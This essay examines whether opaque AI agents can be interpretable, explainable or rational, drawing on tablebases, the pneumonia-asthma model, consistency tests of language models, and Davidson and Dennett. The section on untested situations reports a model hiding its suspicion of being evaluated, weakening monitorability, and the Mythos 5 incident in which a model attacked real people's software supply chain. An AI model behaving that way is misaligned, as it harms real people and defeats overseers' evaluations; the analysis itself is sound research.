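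Those endings can last hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives a record of 262 moves to checkmate with six pieces and 549 with seven. With eight pieces, the researcher Marc Bourzutschky found a position that takes 584 moves to reach checkmate or a decisive change in material.

A player watching the 549-move win might ask why White's 200th move is right. The faithful answer is that the table lists checkmate in another 349 moves after that move, and no alternative is faster. This is true, but it doesn't help a player who wants to know what White is trying to do.

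A different audience might understand a tablebase's moves better. Friedel describes how Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old prodigy, failed to win with the queen against the computer, worked out a strategy that night and played the ending flawlessly the next morning. The moves now made sense to Leko, although the tablebase had not changed. Nobody has shown that a person could do the same for a win that takes 549 moves.

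Whether the tablebase is interpretable depends on the definition. It is algorithmically transparent, because the procedure that builds it can be described in a paragraph. It is also decomposable, since every entry has a clear meaning. But no person can simulate all of it. The seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, and reading them at one per second would take over 12 million years.

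Simulating a single decision is much easier than reading the whole tablebase, because a person can look up a handful of entries by hand. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) treats the work of computing one action and the work of reading the entire policy as separate measures. The tablebase does very well on the first and very badly on the second. It is marked "no" for interpretability in the table of combinations because someone who knows exactly how it works still can't predict its next move without consulting it. A person who only wanted to check that the tablebase was built correctly could reasonably call it interpretable.

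The rationality of Thompson's program depends on the objective. According to Friedel, the program would give up a queen for a rook in a drawn position because the result was still a draw. That loses nothing against a perfect opponent, but it reduces the chance of winning against a person who might blunder.

### Agents that flip coins

Suppose the delivery robot has to recharge, and two identical chargers stand at equal distances to its left and right. It flips a coin and goes left. Both actions have the same value, so its rational value loss is zero. Anyone can also understand its rule. But nothing about the battery, the corridor or the chargers explains why it went left rather than right.

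The robot went left because the coin landed heads. This is a true contrastive explanation, since tails would have sent the robot right, and it may satisfy an engineer reading the log. But it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads. If the coin is truly random, no earlier fact explains that. If software imitates the coin with a fixed calculation, an engineer can trace the result to the calculation's starting number, but that number isn't a reason to prefer the left charger.

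The table therefore lists the coin-flipper as unexplainable to someone who wants to know why it chose one action over another. That person can still get a good explanation of the policy, because flipping a coin is a sensible way to choose between equally good options.

A robot that flips a coin to choose between Go and Recharge is just as easy to understand, but performs much worse. When the four situations are equally common, it averages 6 points a run, compared with 8 for the best policy.

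If an agent follows a fixed rule without randomness, a person who can work through the rule and knows what every part of it means already has a true account of each action. Interpretability in this strong sense therefore comes close to guaranteeing explainability to that person. Explainability doesn't guarantee interpretability, since the tested network robot is explainable but not interpretable.

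### A readable model with a dangerous fault

A well-known real example of an interpretable but defective model comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes as background. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

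Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. On another they scored about 0.02 higher.

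The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors the team asked thought this pattern was probably real, because they regard asthma as a serious risk. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

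The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death summarized the records accurately but was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of these patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk, well below the average of about 11%. A hospital that follows the model sends these patients home, where 20% of them die.

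Testing the model on more records would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same special care. The rule helped the model predict deaths in those records, and became a defect only when the objective was to choose the right treatment.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on real patients, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem. They could have removed asthma from the inputs or trained the networks without patients who had it. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

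Caruana and colleagues say the networks had "certainly" learned the same pattern, but they infer this from the rule learner and don't report a direct test. They could have tested it by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the network again. Repeating this for every input would have found other faults that involve a single input. Testing combinations is harder, since the pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. Readability let doctors spot a fault that nobody had thought to look for, though testing could also have found such faults.

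In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ gives the contribution of one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ the contribution of a pair. People can view each contribution as a graph or a heat map, and the whole model has 56 of them.

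Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It again assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. If so, an expert can delete or redraw the model's graphs for those conditions.

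The model can explain every prediction exactly by listing how much each input raised or lowered the score. "Asthma lowered this patient's score" is a faithful explanation of the prediction, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protected the patient. Caruana and colleagues warn against such causal conclusions because the model learns only which things occur together.

Reading the model also doesn't always show whether it has a fault. The doctors recognised the asthma problem because they already knew about asthma. The graph for age shows small jumps in risk at about 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first, perhaps through changes in activity or health insurance. The second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or be an artefact of the model.

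In *AIR5*, Ong and Gupta (2018) use the pneumonia case to argue that AI systems should be "rationalizable", a term that covers interpretation, logical explanation and honest statements of uncertainty. Using a single term makes it easy to miss that the asthma rule was interpretable and had a good explanation, yet following it could have killed people.

### Whether performance and interpretability trade off in practice

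The eight examples show which combinations are possible, but not which are common. Readable agents might usually perform worse, because a short rule leaves out details that a hard task needs. Or they might usually perform better, because a simple rule is less likely to fit chance patterns, and because people can see its mistakes and fix them.

In the 2015 pneumonia tests, the readable model outperformed the less readable ones it was compared with, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.849 for the best of them. The comparison didn't include the original neural networks, whose reported lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at roughly 0.86.

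On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model scored 0.7833 and the best alternative 0.7835. But this version had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to hold in mind, which made it much harder to understand as a whole. Caruana and colleagues could still explain its predictions one patient at a time. For example, one patient's predicted risk of returning was 93%, mostly because of frequent recent hospital stays.

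Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison for agents. They took networks that others had trained on 16 tasks, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, and trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate them, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. They rewrote these policies as plain step-by-step programs and measured how long each took to choose an action and how much memory it occupied. The study used these measures as a proxy for human understanding and had no human participants.

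The imitations almost always matched the original networks on the eight simplest tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. The best compromise was a small neural network in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, but a tree in the game Pong. In Seaquest, a game whose situations take 180 numbers to describe, none of the simple policies reached the target score. All of them were small, though, so a larger tree might have succeeded.

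Kohler and colleagues also report that Pong requires "a minimum level of interpretability" to solve, but this can only be true of the imitations of the original network. The researchers set the target for each Atari game no higher than the original network's score, so that network, though complicated, had already solved Pong.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are five of their ten results, with higher rewards being better:

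| Task | Reward of the network | Reward of the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Swimmer (simulated swimming robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d (simulated walking robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The decision trees did about as well as the neural networks on the easier tasks, and better in LunarLander. They earned 44% less reward than the networks in HalfCheetah and 54% less in Walker2d.

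These losses are compatible with the more optimistic results from Kohler and colleagues, who count HalfCheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000. The tree that earned 5,023 would easily pass that threshold, despite being far worse than the network it copied. In Walker2d, the tree's 1,815 would pass Ringer and Tokic's threshold of 1,500 but not Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 2,000. Whether a readable policy is good enough therefore depends partly on whether the standard is a fixed target or the best available agent.

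A tree with 1,024 leaves is also too large for most people to understand, so Ringer and Tokic tried to shrink the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the agent uses each branch, removes the least-used branches and puts them back if the reward falls too far. In CartPole, it cut the tree to six leaves without losing reward. In most tasks, reward declined as the trees shrank and dropped sharply after some point.

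The decline wasn't always steady. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the average reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116 leaves, then recovered to 206.4 with 32 leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that fit chance patterns in its training data. That may be right, but rewards varied by roughly 90 to 165 points around these averages, so part of the recovery could be due to chance.

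## Whether a black-box agent can be rational

The network robot earns 8 points a run, the most that its four situations allow, although nobody understands how its network decides. It is therefore a black-box agent that is rational in the output sense. The general case for such agents has two premises:

- An agent is rational to the degree that its actions serve the stated objective.
- People can observe and score an agent's actions without understanding how it works.

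If the first premise is true, an opaque agent can be rational, because the definition doesn't mention how the agent works. If the second is also true, people can find out whether a particular one is rational. Critics of the first premise think rationality depends on how an agent chooses its actions. The second premise clearly holds for the delivery robot, but it is harder to defend for an agent that will meet far more situations than anyone can test.

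### Irrational agents and arational abilities

Füchslin and Flumini (2022), in *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, call an agent irrational if it performs badly, and call its ability arational if nobody can give a suitable description of how the agent does what it does. A neural network that performs well is then a rational agent with an arational ability.

What counts as a suitable description matters, because a printout of a network's weights is complete, unambiguous and sufficient to build an exact copy. Füchslin and Flumini exclude such printouts by setting four requirements:

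- R1: The description uses a public language and has a definite structure, such as a list of steps.
- R2: Fixed rules build it up from simpler parts.
- R3: Anyone familiar with the system can check that it is correctly formed.
- R4: Its parts have a meaning in the subject it describes, and together they determine the meaning of the whole.

The rule robot's line of code meets all four. The network robot's weights fail R4, because a weight of 0.37 has no evident meaning in terms of batteries or corridors. Füchslin and Flumini support this with an example in which the input format changes. If the battery sensor starts reporting volts instead of "high" or "low", an engineer can rewrite one condition in the rule. The network would need retraining, or an extra program to translate volts back into the old format.

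An ability can stop being arational without any change to the agent, if someone finds a description that meets R4. Cammarata's audit of neurons is a step towards such a description. Füchslin and Flumini leave open whether one always exists. They give ordinary language as a doubtful case, since educated people reliably recognise grammatical sentences, but attempts to write down the rules have produced only approximations.

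People have arational abilities too. A parent who can't describe how to ride a bicycle can still tell a child how to learn. Füchslin and Flumini argue that machine learning likewise needs only a clear account of how the system learned, and that an account of how it performs the task is desirable but unnecessary. The pneumonia project is a counterexample if the aim is safe use. Its researchers knew exactly how they had trained their neural networks, but still rejected the networks because they might have learned dangerous patterns.

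Mathematics is a better case for their view. A finished proof meets all four requirements, but mathematicians usually find it through guesses and rough sketches that don't meet them. If an opaque agent produces a proof, people can check every step without knowing how the agent found it.

### Testing whether choices are consistent

Most actions don't come with a proof, and often nobody knows what each action is worth. Economists have a test for such cases that uses only the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has 10 coins to spend on batteries and tyres for the delivery robots, and it shops twice, at different prices.

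| Price of a battery | Price of a tyre | What the agent buys | Cost | Cost of its other purchase at these prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 batteries, 4 tyres | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 batteries, 2 tyres | 10 | 8 |

On the first trip, the agent could have bought 4 batteries and 2 tyres for 8 coins and spent the other 2 coins on more of both. If it prefers more goods to fewer and chooses what it likes best, it must rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). On the second trip, it could have bought 2 batteries and 4 tyres for 8 coins, so it must also rank (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4). Its utility U would then have to satisfy both U(2, 4) > U(4, 2) and U(4, 2) > U(2, 4), which is impossible. No stable utility that increases with the quantity of goods could therefore produce these two purchases.

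*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the general rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), as a test for AI systems. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when it could have afforded the other. If the agent reveals that it prefers A to B and B to C, it also reveals that it prefers A to C. GARP then forbids the agent from buying C at prices where A would have cost less.

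The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (A concave function favours mixtures over extremes.) As Andrews points out, if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, no further analysis of the same purchases could show a violation of this standard.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how close an agent's choices are to being consistent. A bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which the choices no longer contradict each other. In the example, the agent spends 10 coins each time and each rejected bundle costs 8. The contradiction remains for any e above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8, so the agent scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1.

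The index can miss a violation when a rejected bundle costs exactly the amount spent. For example, an agent that buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 1) and (6, 4) at prices (2, 1) violates GARP but still scores 1. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random almost certainly avoids such ties, provided the agent spends its whole budget each time.

A similar test works for beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the corridor being clear and 0.5 to it being blocked, and will bet at those odds. Someone could sell it one ticket for 0.6 coins that pays 1 coin if the corridor is clear, and another for 0.5 coins that pays 1 coin if it is blocked. The agent would pay 1.1 coins and get 1 back either way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from guaranteed losses of this kind exactly when its stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution.

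### How consistent language models are

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the purchasing test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or to someone else, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

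They then changed the format in two ways. In one, they quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the affordable bundles unchanged. In the other, they offered a list of 11 bundles instead of a free choice. The table gives average scores on Afriat's index.

| Kind of choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
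| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

A high score is evidence of rationality only if the agent could easily have failed. With the two shopping trips in the earlier example, a buyer who picked a random point on each budget line would break the axiom only one time in nine. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of simulated random buyers broke it when making 25 choices, so GPT-3.5 did not pass by luck.

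The drop after rewording is more revealing than the high baseline. People's scores also fell with the new formats, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when a format is unfamiliar, but they did not study the mechanism. An owner who had tested only the original wording would not have known to expect the drop.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the efficiency test on four newer models and found GPT and DeepSeek more consistent than Qwen and Llama. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. The researchers could read the internal scores of seven open-weight models directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they had to ask repeatedly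 and count the answers.

Both groups did well on the basic requirements. All 12 models always favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. Their preferences were almost never circular. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest on this measure, at 0.857 out of 1, and the other 11 models scored at least 0.957.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly inferior. The odds of choosing one of the original two over the other should have stayed the same, but scores on this measure ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The order of preference mostly stayed the same while its strength changed, so the fault matters most when a model is close to indifferent between the options. The fault appeared in models with hidden internals as well as open ones, so detecting it didn't require access to those internals.

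Moral choices gave less consistent results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and say which violation was worse. If a model judges violation A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the principles can explain its answers. Each model judged 12 sets of stories. In 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices, the majority preferences across all pairs fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets still fitted when the researchers required at least 90% agreement in each pair.

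Swapping which story came first changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Grok had ranked one of the seven principles as the worst to violate, and after a swap that principle fell to sixth. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. An evaluator who published only the averages would have reported a consistent moral outlook that those three models did not show in any set.

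These moral and investment tests both measured immediate answers, without written reasoning, which seems to help. Andrews reports that *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested models on four axioms of expected utility, found widespread violations, but far fewer in models that reasoned at greater length.

It is also unclear whose consistency these tests measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, the version and the subject. A model can play a cautious pensioner in one conversation and a gambler in the next, and the choices it makes in the two roles need not be consistent with each other. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that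 role.

### Measuring lost value in language models

Consistency tests don't show whether an agent serves the objective its owner cares about. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, test this directly by adapting the measure for reinforcement-learning agents to language models. Their rational value risk is

R = E[U(ideal answer)] − E[U(actual answer)],

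where U scores an answer between 0 and 1, and E averages over the questions and over repeated answers to each. The researchers normally sampled 64 answers per question. The calculation uses only answers, so it works for models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. On MathArena, a set of competition mathematics problems, the results include these:

| Model | How the researchers ran it | Rational value risk |
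| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Through an interface | 0.414 ± 0.102 |
| GPT-5.5 | Through an interface | 0.431 ± 0.107 |
| GPT-5.2 | Through an interface | 0.510 ± 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | From its weights | 0.885 ± 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | From its weights | 0.997 ± 0.002 |

The top three models are clearly better than the bottom two, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the top three.

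The numbers are less informative about rationality than the name suggests. For problems with a known answer, Qian and He give a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer 0, and set the ideal score to 1. The formula then reduces to the error rate, or 1 minus the share of correct answers. GPT-5.5's risk of 0.431 means it got about 57% of its answers right.

An error rate doesn't show whether an agent lacks an ability or has it and fails to use it. In the paper's formal definition, the ideal is the best performance any choice of the model's weights could achieve. Nobody knows what that best performance is for GPT-5.5. Setting it to 1 assumes some choice of weights would solve every problem, which is like calling the robot with the one-sensor chip irrational because it can't check two sensors.

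The limit on answer length may also have reduced the models' performance. The paper lists a maximum of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, per answer for its comparison of models. If this limit also applied to GPT-5.5, it may have cut short some solutions that were counted as errors. Qian and He found that length matters in smaller models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the risk for Tülu-3-8B fell from 0.858 with no room for reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048.

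Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help distinguish inability from inconsistency. Suppose model A always solves problem 1 and never solves problem 2, while model B solves each half the time. Both have a risk of 0.5, but A apparently can't solve problem 2, whereas B can solve both, though unreliably. If B's wrong answers vary, asking it many times and taking the most common answer would remove most of its errors.

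Qian and He ran this kind of vote. On a set of harder mathematics problems, raising the number of votes from 2 to 32 cut the risk for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.451 to 0.212, so about half of its errors were avoidable without changing its weights. The gains were smaller on MathArena, which suggests that more of the errors there came from inability. Even avoidable errors may not be irrational, though, because 32 votes take 16 times as much computation as 2, and a correct answer may not be worth the extra computation.

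Open-ended conversation has no correct answer to compare with, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for the ideal and had language models judge the answers. Because the judge defines the objective, the choice of judge heavily affected the measured risk. On one set of prompts, the risk for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.034 when it judged itself and 0.208 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged it.

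### Does rationality require the right process?

All these tests measure outputs, but many people think rationality depends on how the outputs are produced. Herbert Simon, the economist who developed the idea of bounded rationality, called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. His notion is close to process rationality, and an agent can pass the tests without deliberating in this way.

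For example, an agent that always spends half its budget on batteries and half on tyres gets a perfect score on the purchasing test, because its choices maximise the number of batteries multiplied by the number of tyres. But the agent can split its budget this way without comparing any bundles or having any use for either good. Economists accept this. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) says that consumers who pass the test behave as if they were maximising utility, though not consciously.

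The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and converses by looking up the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking. A similar machine that stored the best action for every situation would have output rationality but would not reason about anything.

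Block's example shows that good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee good reasoning. The example is a weaker reason to doubt real agents, because their lookup tables would be too large to build. The delivery robot's table has four entries. With 20 more yes-or-no sensors it would have about 4 million, and with 100 sensors in total it would have about 10³⁰. A much smaller network that acts well in situations new to it can't have a stored answer for each one, so it must use something more general. This could still be a crude shortcut like the half-and-half rule instead of sound reasoning.

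The objection also doesn't show that opaque agents lack procedural rationality. Opacity prevents us from checking whether a network weighs its options carefully, but the network might still do so in a way nobody has traced.

Some philosophers also require a rational agent to be able to give reasons. Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown?*, attributes this view to Robert Brandom and Jürgen Habermas. For Brandom, making a claim commits the speaker to defending it. For Habermas, a rational speaker responds to challenges with evidence and argument, and implicitly claims that each statement is true, sincere and appropriate. Kibble suggests extending this to actions, so a robot that recharged would have to be able to defend doing so.

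A rule-based robot that cannot speak fails this requirement even though everyone understands it, while an opaque language model could meet part of it by answering questions fluently. But those answers may not be sincere. Models' explanations often leave out hints that changed their answers, so an outsider still has to test whether a good defence describes what produced the action.

Kibble also reports the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's view that a theory of rationality should guide an agent's choices, assess them, and explain or predict them from the agent's beliefs and desires. Bermúdez argues that decision theory can't do all three at once. If he is right, calling the network robot rational because it scores 8 points a run may be a good assessment of its actions without explaining them.

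### Every agent maximises something

An observer who may choose the objective after seeing the behaviour can make any agent look rational, so calling the agent rational doesn't rule out any behaviour. For example, the corridor robot scores perfectly if the objective awards one point whenever the robot goes through a clear corridor or recharges at a blocked one. Even a robot that acts at random maximises a utility that awards a point for each action it happened to take.

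The simplest remedy is to set the objective before evaluating the agent. The delivery robot's payoff table was set before anyone scored the three robots, so the corridor robot could fail, and it did. Qian and He's mathematics tests share this strength because nobody can redefine the correct answers to suit the model.

Consistency tests avoid the problem differently, by limiting which utility functions an observer may attribute to the agent. In Afriat's theorem, utility must increase with the quantity of goods and can't change from one purchase to the next. Without the first condition, an agent could be indifferent between all bundles, and any purchase would then be optimal. Under these limits, nearly all random buyers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues fail the test. But the test can detect inconsistency only if some of the budgets cross, so that each allows purchases the other doesn't.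 An agent that always shops at the same prices will pass whatever it buys.

An agent can also pass a consistency test with almost any objective. An agent that spends everything on batteries is consistent, but useless to an owner who needs tyres. Andrews stresses that many utility functions can fit the same purchases, and that a consistent model's goals could still be terrible. Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is a separate problem, which also arises when people try to understand an agent by assuming that it is rational.

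Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, address the complaint that utilities are easy to fit. They argue that a model with real preferences should extend them sensibly to new cases. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

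GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of sequences without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The standard is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail. But a model that always picked the first option listed would score 100%, because the researchers alternated the order and the model would choose every version exactly half the time. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measure the overall trend. Their results suggest that a utility function fitted to one set of a model's choices may predict its other choices poorly.

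### Situations that nobody tested

Four trials cover every situation the delivery robot can meet, but testers of larger agents have to generalise from a sample. If an agent handles 300 randomly chosen situations without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would fail about 10 times a day. This estimate also assumes that deployment resembles the test. The corridor robot could pass 3 million trials in the hall where its battery never runs low without ever being tested on a low battery.

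The assumption fails badly when someone is looking for weaknesses. Go programs that beat the best human players have lost to opponents using strange tactics that a competent amateur could handle. The programs' record against normal opponents was evidence of skill at normal Go, but it was little evidence of skill in positions that rarely arise unless an opponent creates them deliberately.

Language models complicate testing because they may recognise a test. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the model apparently believed that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. This doesn't prove that the model acted differently. But if suspicion does change a model's behaviour, the tests measure how it acts when it suspects a test, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Monitoring the model in use could help, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's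 AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in July 2026, when the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during a test of its hacking skills. In reconstructions of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

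If the model had had good grounds to believe that its targets were simulated, its attack might have been rational relative to its beliefs, like the rule robot's trip with a faulty sensor. Its grounds were invalid, which makes that defence much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model appears to know it is in one.

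### What outsiders can establish

An outsider can show that an opaque agent has output rationality for a particular objective and range of situations. The evidence is strongest when the objective is fixed in advance, the value of each action or the correct answer is known, and the tests resemble deployment. The tests should include reworded and reordered versions of the same problem, and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. The four trials of the network robot fully meet this standard for the payoff table. No existing test of a general-purpose language model comes close to covering everything people use it for.

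When nobody knows the value of each action, consistency tests can support only the weaker conclusion that some stable objective fits the choices observed so far.

Bounded optimality is harder to establish, because it compares an agent with every other program its hardware could run. To judge the robot that checks only its battery, an observer has to know that its chip can read only one sensor. Watching the robot would reveal that it errs when the battery is high and the corridor is blocked, but not whether another program on the same chip could avoid the mistake.

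Behaviour can count against process rationality more easily than in its favour. Wasson and colleagues point out that if a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no process that applies a single ranking could have produced those choices, whatever reasons the model gives. If the choices do fit a ranking, the model may still have made them in a way unrelated to the values at stake. Showing that an agent reached a good action by sound reasoning requires evidence of the reasoning itself, which researchers can so far only partly obtain for the largest networks.

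## Whether understanding an agent requires that it be rational

Looking for evidence of an agent's reasoning suggests understanding the agent first and then judging whether it is rational. Some philosophers reverse this order, arguing that nobody can identify an agent's beliefs and goals without first assuming that it is largely rational.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

The philosopher Donald Davidson made this argument about language in his essay *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker whose language nobody has translated, and who says a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence probably means "it is raining", but only if the speaker believes it is raining. The interpreter can't find out what the speaker believes by asking, because that requires knowing what the speaker's sentences mean.

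Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together logically (coherence) and that most of them are true (correspondence). Similarly, if a delivery robot emits a high tone at clear corridors and a low tone at blocked ones, an engineer will translate the high tone as "clear", because that makes the robot's reports true. If the engineer allowed that the robot might be wrong every time, the high tone could just as well mean "blocked".

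Davidson treated charity as more than a useful first guess. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he held that attributing beliefs correctly requires attention to norms of coherence and rationality. He also held that only creatures in communication with others can think. On that view, a delivery robot that communicates with no one has no beliefs to interpret, so his argument about attributing beliefs doesn't apply to it.

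Reason explanations have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the "primary reason" for an action as a belief and a desire that together make sense of the action. However, Rawling notes that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, respect the principle of charity and fit everything the speaker does.

### Predicting a machine by what it ought to do

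Daniel Dennett applied a similar argument to machines in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways, called stances, to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the computer's circuits. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes every part works as intended. From the intentional stance, one works out the best move given the computer's goals and information, and expects the computer to play it. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

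Dennett argues that the intentional stance is useless without an assumption of rationality. If a mouse believes that there is a cat on its left and wants to avoid cats, one can predict that it will go right only by assuming that it draws the obvious conclusion. If it might do something "utterly stupid" given its beliefs, one cannot use those beliefs to predict what it will do.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the procedure. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A customer who knows the delivery robot's payoffs but not its code can follow these steps. The robot ought to want points and ought to know its battery level, so it should go only when the battery is high and the corridor is clear. This prediction is correct for the rule robot and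 the network robot in all four situations, and for the corridor robot in three.

Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knows or wants, and only later question its rationality. This approach works well for the corridor robot. Suppose the robot can't tell whether its battery is high or low, and the two are equally likely. In a clear corridor, going averages (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points and recharging averages (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, so going is as good as recharging. In a blocked corridor, going averages 2 and recharging 7, so the robot should recharge. The corridor robot therefore behaves as a rational robot without a battery reading might.

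The assumption of rationality risks becoming empty if observers can always rescue it in this way. Dennett guards against this by requiring the intentional stance to supply predictions that people could not otherwise make. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but treating it as one yields no new predictions, because people already know that it won't move.

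Dennett also denies that the intentional stance is just a shortcut for people who can't follow the physics. He imagines Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords but might still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. Similarly, someone could trace every multiplication in the network robot without noticing that the rule robot would serve its customers equally well.

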